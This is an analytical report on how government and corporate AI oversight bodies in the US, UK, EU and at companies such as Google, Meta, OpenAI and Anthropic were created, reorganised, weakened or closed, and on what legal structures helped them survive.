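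A detailed report on how a model helps with cyberattacks could itself help attackers, which would justify withholding some results, but hardly all of them. The centre's earlier reports gave overall scores without explaining how to carry out an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" instead of evidence they can check. The same applies to a government body's assurance that a model is safe.

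### Closer to the White House

Lutnick had asked Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre in about April. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. The Information's source at the White House blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the details remain uncertain.

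Critics worry that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please technology companies. The danger is greatest when a test embarrasses a company that the president supports. An informal arrangement increases the danger because outsiders can't tell who approved or blocked a report. The centre had little formal protection before, because the president can also dismiss the commerce secretary, but its reports had to pass through an organisation with a long reputation for careful measurement.

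Others think closer ties could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because a body with $10 million a year and an acting director has little influence over the world's richest companies, and its results matter more if they reach the people who decide what to do about a dangerous model.

So far, more evidence supports the critics' view. The centre stopped publishing a couple of months after the two White House officials became involved, and its budget had not grown by November. But Congress sets that budget once a year, so an increase would take longer to appear than a loss of independence. It is also unclear whether Kratsios or Cairncross was involved in the decision to stop publishing. A larger budget for 2027 would support the more hopeful view, especially if the centre also published results that an American company disliked.

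### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

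Such senior members can settle disputes between departments, which a unit inside NIST cannot. But they have very little time, so the Force will probably depend on other people's technical work, and CAISSI is an obvious source. Yet the centre's officials are due to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, not to Clayton. Counting the Commerce Department and the NSA, at least five offices now have some say over how the government examines advanced models. The White House wanted to simplify coordination by bringing the centre closer, but the new Force could easily complicate it again.

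The next president could easily close the Force. That matters less for a body meant to coordinate one administration than for a testing centre, which needs to keep its staff and compare results over many years.

### A bill to put the centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would write the centre into statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

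The unanimous committee vote suggests that the centre has support in both parties, and OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. However, the bill still had to pass both chambers. Obernolte is also working on a broader and much more controversial draft that combines a permanent centre with limits on many state AI laws. If the two proposals are merged, opponents of those limits will have a reason to vote against the centre too.

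A statute would stop a commerce secretary from closing the centre, but would not by itself have prevented most of what happened in 2026. A statutory centre can still have an acting director, and Congress can authorise $20 million without providing it. To protect the centre's work, legislators would have to add specific duties, such as publishing a summary of each test within a set time unless the director explains the delay to Congress in writing. They could also require the centre to tell Congress when anyone outside it changes a finding.

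### British bodies and what survived them

None of the main British AI bodies rested on a statute, so ministers could reorganise them without asking Parliament.

The AI Council, a group of outside experts, began advising ministers in 2019. Its main recommendation, in the *AI Roadmap* of January 2021, was a national AI strategy, which the government published that September. When the members' terms ended in 2023, ministers did not appoint a new council and relied instead on a new taskforce and less formal advice. The government lost a standing group that could criticise how it carried out the strategy.

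The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation started in 2018 with a staff of officials and an independent advisory board. Ministers intended to put it on a statutory footing eventually but never did. In September 2023 they let the board end, which removed the part of the centre that could most easily disagree with the government in public. In February 2024 the staff became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit inside the science and technology department, which continued the centre's work on checking AI systems and on a standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use.

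The best-funded British body had four names in less than two years. The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. It became the AI Safety Institute in November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

| Change | What continued | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce to AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | The chair, researchers, and access to computing power | A permanent institute replaced a temporary team |
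| AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, February 2025 | The chair, staff, and tests for dangerous abilities | More work on crime and national security; no focus on bias or freedom of speech |

The British institute kept testing models and publishing research after each change, but whether it "continued" depends partly on which of its tasks one needed. People who cared mainly about biased algorithms had reason to object to the name it took in February 2025, while those who worried about AI-assisted weapons lost little.

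The British institute had no stronger legal basis than the American centre, but it has been much more stable, perhaps partly because it has more money. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies that the British institute gets roughly $80 million a year. A well-paid team with plenty of computing power is easier to keep together, and companies have more to gain from working with it. British ministers also wanted their country to lead in AI safety, which may explain both the money and the stability.

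The closure of the science and technology department, which hosted the institute, has now moved responsibility for AI closer to the prime minister. That could bring influence or political pressure, much as in Washington, but it's too early to tell which.

### European bodies fixed in law

The EU wrote its main AI bodies into the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. They have different jobs:

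- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task.
- The AI Board has one representative from each member state and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently.
- The scientific panel consists of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to serious risks from a model.
- The advisory forum brings in companies, civil society and academics.

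No commissioner alone can abolish the AI Board or the scientific panel. The AI Office is a little less secure, because the Commission set it up by its own decision in January 2024 and the Act defines it as a function of the Commission, not a separate agency. The Commission could therefore divide the office's staff among several departments without legislators' approval, as long as someone still did the office's work.

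In 2026, legislators changed the tasks of these bodies through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law. The AI Office became the supervisor of many AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a company's chatbot based on its own model. It also became responsible for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including law enforcement. Having one supervisor for both the model and the product means companies deal with fewer offices, but the AI Office needs more staff and its mistakes will have wider effects.

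The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Eight months is fast for EU legislation, but legislators can alter a body by statute this quickly when they agree and a deadline is close.

That deadline also shows that a permanent body gives companies little certainty about future rules. The Act's duties for many high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The supervisors stayed the same, but the amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and it became law only six days before the old date. Companies had known for months that a delay was likely, but those that prepared early had paid for work they did not yet need.

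### Planned and abrupt endings

Congress created the US National Security Commission on AI in 2018 as a temporary body to study what AI meant for national security, and later extended its term by a year, to October 2021. The commission's 15 members published their final report in March 2021, which left seven months to explain the recommendations to officials and legislators. The report included draft legal text, and Congress put some of the commission's proposals into annual defence laws.

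Its records were also fairly easy to find afterwards. The University of North Texas, which works with the US National Archives, keeps a copy of the commission's website. The chair, Eric Schmidt, started a privately funded project to continue the work and hired some of the former staff. This preserved their knowledge, but a group that depends on a wealthy former technology executive is less accountable to the public than a commission of Congress.

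The Homeland Security Department's AI Safety and Security Board lasted about nine months. Biden's 2023 order called for it, and the department announced its 22 members in April 2024, among them the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. In November it published a framework that set out what AI developers, cloud companies and operators of infrastructure such as power grids should do to keep AI safe. On 20 January 2025, Trump's first day in office, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees.

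The department did not have to withdraw the voluntary framework, but the people who had negotiated it could no longer promote or update it, and no successor took over the task. Federal law requires the department to keep the board's official records but does not require anyone to use them. The same dismissals stopped the Cyber Safety Review Board partway through its investigation into Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. An abrupt closure does the most harm to unfinished work like this, because a partial investigation is rarely much use.

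The commission succeeded partly for reasons other than its end date. It had three years to write one report, whereas the board was supposed to give continuing advice. Many of the commission's proposals also suited what Congress already wanted, such as staying ahead of China. Still, the board could have prepared better for a change of president, for instance by naming an organisation to maintain the framework if the board closed.

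### The institutes' network

The national institutes also work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US as its first chair. The network has no treaty, and its members keep their own staff and budgets. They run joint tests, for example to check whether two institutes get the same result from the same model in different languages.

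In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The new name omits "safety", a word the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names. It also describes the joint work quite accurately. Members can agree on how to measure what a model does even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

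This loose arrangement made it easy for the network to adjust to a new American government, which might well have left if the rules had been binding. But the network depends on what its members are willing to share. If the American centre no longer publishes its findings, its partners may still see them privately or may lose access too, and either could happen without a change to the network's name or membership.

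### Statute against executive decision

These cases give some support to the idea that a statute protects a body's existence. The only statutory body in the first table that closed was the one Congress designed to be temporary. Among the non-statutory bodies, the Homeland Security board and the UK's AI Council ended after executive decisions. This fits Lewis's findings on US agencies.

The table has far too few bodies to prove that legal basis affects survival. Excluding the temporary commission, none of the five statutory bodies closed, while two of the six others did. If legal basis made no difference, both closures would still fall among those six about 27% of the time (15 of the 55 possible pairs). The four EU bodies also come from a single law and would probably survive or close together. Counting them as one body raises the figure to 54%.

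The bodies differ in more than their legal basis. Those created by statute needed broad support to be set up, and the EU ones have not yet faced a majority that wanted to abolish them. The American bodies have been through only one change of president since 2023. Most of the bodies without a statute advise or test, while the EU's AI Office enforces rules that companies and national authorities have to work with every day, so closing it would be disruptive whatever its legal basis.

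Whether a body has survived also depends on whether one counts its formal existence or its influence and public output. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces the law that established the National AI Advisory Committee. Only Congress can repeal that law, but a president who disliked the committee's advice could ignore it. Any commerce secretary could have closed the American testing centre, yet it still exists under its third name, even though the executive order it was set up to serve is no longer in force. The public has learned very little from the centre since the summer of 2026.

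## AI councils inside companies

Some companies have set up councils to oversee their own AI work. A company can dissolve its own council, a power it does not have over a government institute that tests its models. The company usually also writes the council's mandate, chooses its members and funds it.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, identify five choices that a company has to make when it sets up such a body:

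- responsibilities: what the body may and must do, such as advising directors or reviewing new models
- structure: whether it is part of the company or a separate legal entity
- membership: who sits on it, and how they join and leave
- decision-making: how members vote, and whether their decisions bind the company
- resources: what money and other support it gets

A council's structure matters most for how easily the company can dissolve it. Managers can disband an internal body whenever they like. A separate entity with a contract is a more credible commitment, but Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept one because it takes power away from them.

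### Closures at Google, DeepMind Health and Axon

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were supposed to meet four times a year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned in protest at how Google set up the council. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met. The company said it would find other ways to get outside opinions, but did not create another council of this kind.

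The choice of the first members can threaten a whole board, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate committee should often choose them. A procedure for replacing one member might also have saved Google's council, though removing James would have angered her supporters.

DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014, appointed a panel of independent reviewers in 2016 for its health unit, which was developing an app for British hospitals. The reviewers examined how the unit handled patient data and published a report each year. In June 2018 they asked how well the unit could resist if its parent company, Alphabet, told it to break its promises. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the app's team would move to Google and that the panel would end. It said that a panel designed for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global effort. Google did not replace the panel with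 an equivalent. The reviewers could not stop the move, but the hospitals had to consent before their contracts could pass to Google.

Axon makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police. Its AI ethics board advised on new products and had some influence. In 2019, for example, Axon followed its advice not to put facial recognition in body cameras. In the spring of 2022 a majority of the board advised against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, following a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced, without consulting the board, that it planned to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Later that year it set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

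Axon's board ended because its members resigned, not because the company dissolved it. Resigning publicly was probably their strongest option, but they could do it only once, and Axon then wrote the new council's mandate.

The evidence on all three closures comes from press reports and from statements by the companies and the members. The bodies were public and had well-known members, so people noticed when they ended. A company can close an internal committee without telling anyone. When Microsoft cut an internal AI ethics team in 2023, the public found out from a news report based on employees' accounts. Nobody can work out how often companies close such bodies, and closures that involved a public dispute are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

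### The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it through a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named people. According to Schuett and colleagues, Meta appoints the trustees, who manage and fund a separate company that has contracts with the board's members. Members serve three-year terms, which can be renewed twice.

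Under the board's charter, the trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about a post. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board.

Meta can still decide how much more money to provide. It committed $130 million in 2019, which was supposed to last about six years, and another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take this money back, but the board will need more once it has spent these funds. If Meta refused, the board could close without anyone amending the charter.

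Meta can also make important decisions without the board. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its advice on general policy does not. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the US and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board's powers did not change, but it now had to apply rules it had not helped to write. It later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily.

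### OpenAI's board and safety committee

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive in 2023, but employees and investors defeated the board without needing to amend OpenAI's charter. The directors of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft.

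In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left it in September, when it became a committee of outside directors with the power to delay a model's release. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change on certain terms:

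- The safety committee stays part of the foundation and can halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can observe its board meetings.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

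The foundation's directors decide who sits on the safety committee. At the time of the restructuring, all of them except Kolter were also directors of the company, so the committee was supposed to check most of the people who could most easily weaken it. However, they could not abandon the terms quietly, because an attorney general could take them to court. This outside check is the most useful part of the arrangement, though it depends on whether the officials in office want to enforce the terms.

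### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted its directors to balance shareholders' interests against the public's when their decisions could have very wide effects. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

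Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, sets out the trust's powers. A special share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, or four of the seven, as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reports. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), so its influence depends mainly on the directors it chooses.

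Anthropic's seven founders control another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The trust's share has no end date, but the founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

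However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's charter as it stood before the share sale. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. From this, loops concluded that any way of overruling the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

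Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) reads the later filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees have their own class of shares, which lets them vote only on limited matters. At OpenAI, employees helped overrule a board by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees have a formal role in a similar decision. The founders would have to persuade them and accept bad publicity, but would not need approval from anyone outside the company.

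An empty seat can also weaken the trust. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, and loops noted that his seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, who could break most ties. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

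The trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from a stock-exchange rule requiring an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

### The six bodies compared

The table applies the five design choices to all six bodies. The entries for OpenAI describe the terms of October 2025.

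| Body | Responsibilities | Structure | Membership | Decision-making | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Advise on AI ethics | Outside advisers to the company | Eight people chosen by Google | Advice only | Four meetings a year planned |
| DeepMind Health panel | Review the health unit's work | Outside reviewers of one unit | Experts chosen by DeepMind | Public reports, not binding | Unpaid members; small budget from DeepMind |
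| Axon's board | Advise on police technology | Outside advisers to the company | Eleven people; Axon chose the first members | Advice only | $5,000 a year per member, plus $5,000 a meeting |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Review decisions about posts | Separate company under a trust | About 20 people; a board committee selects new ones | Binding on individual posts | Trust funded by Meta; paid part-time members |
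| OpenAI's safety committee | Oversee safety and security | Committee of the foundation | Directors of the foundation | Can halt a release | Briefings from the company |
| Anthropic's trust | Protect the company's public purpose | Separate trust with a special share | Up to five trustees, who elect their successors | Elects four of seven directors | Advance notice of some major actions |

The three bodies that closed could only advise, and in each case the company chose at least the first members. This fits the idea that legal structure protects a body, but the companies that gave up more power may also have been more committed to oversight from the start. The protections at OpenAI and Anthropic are also recent. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

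### The companies' case for keeping control

Companies reply that a board nobody can change may itself fail, because its members might stop doing the work or come under the influence of a rival, an investor or a government. KSL reports that Anthropic's filing allows for the trust's share to disappear in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

A body that chooses its own members is at risk of capture. If Anthropic's trustees decide by simple majority, three people with a shared agenda could replace the other two within a year and then control every later appointment. The filing describes a similar risk, that the share could pass to somebody with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions, but experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure public benefit,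 so these provisions might not restrain a captured board much.

OpenAI's experience gives the companies' argument some support. A law firm hired by the company later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety, had led to Altman's dismissal, and that his conduct had not required it. If so, it was useful that employees and investors could press the board to reverse its decision. But they could have put the same pressure on a board that had dismissed a chief executive for hiding a dangerous flaw.

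Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and that disagreement over a decision should never be a reason. A company could then remove a negligent or corrupt member but could not punish an inconvenient one. This rule would not have protected OpenAI's directors, who left under pressure rather than through formal removal.
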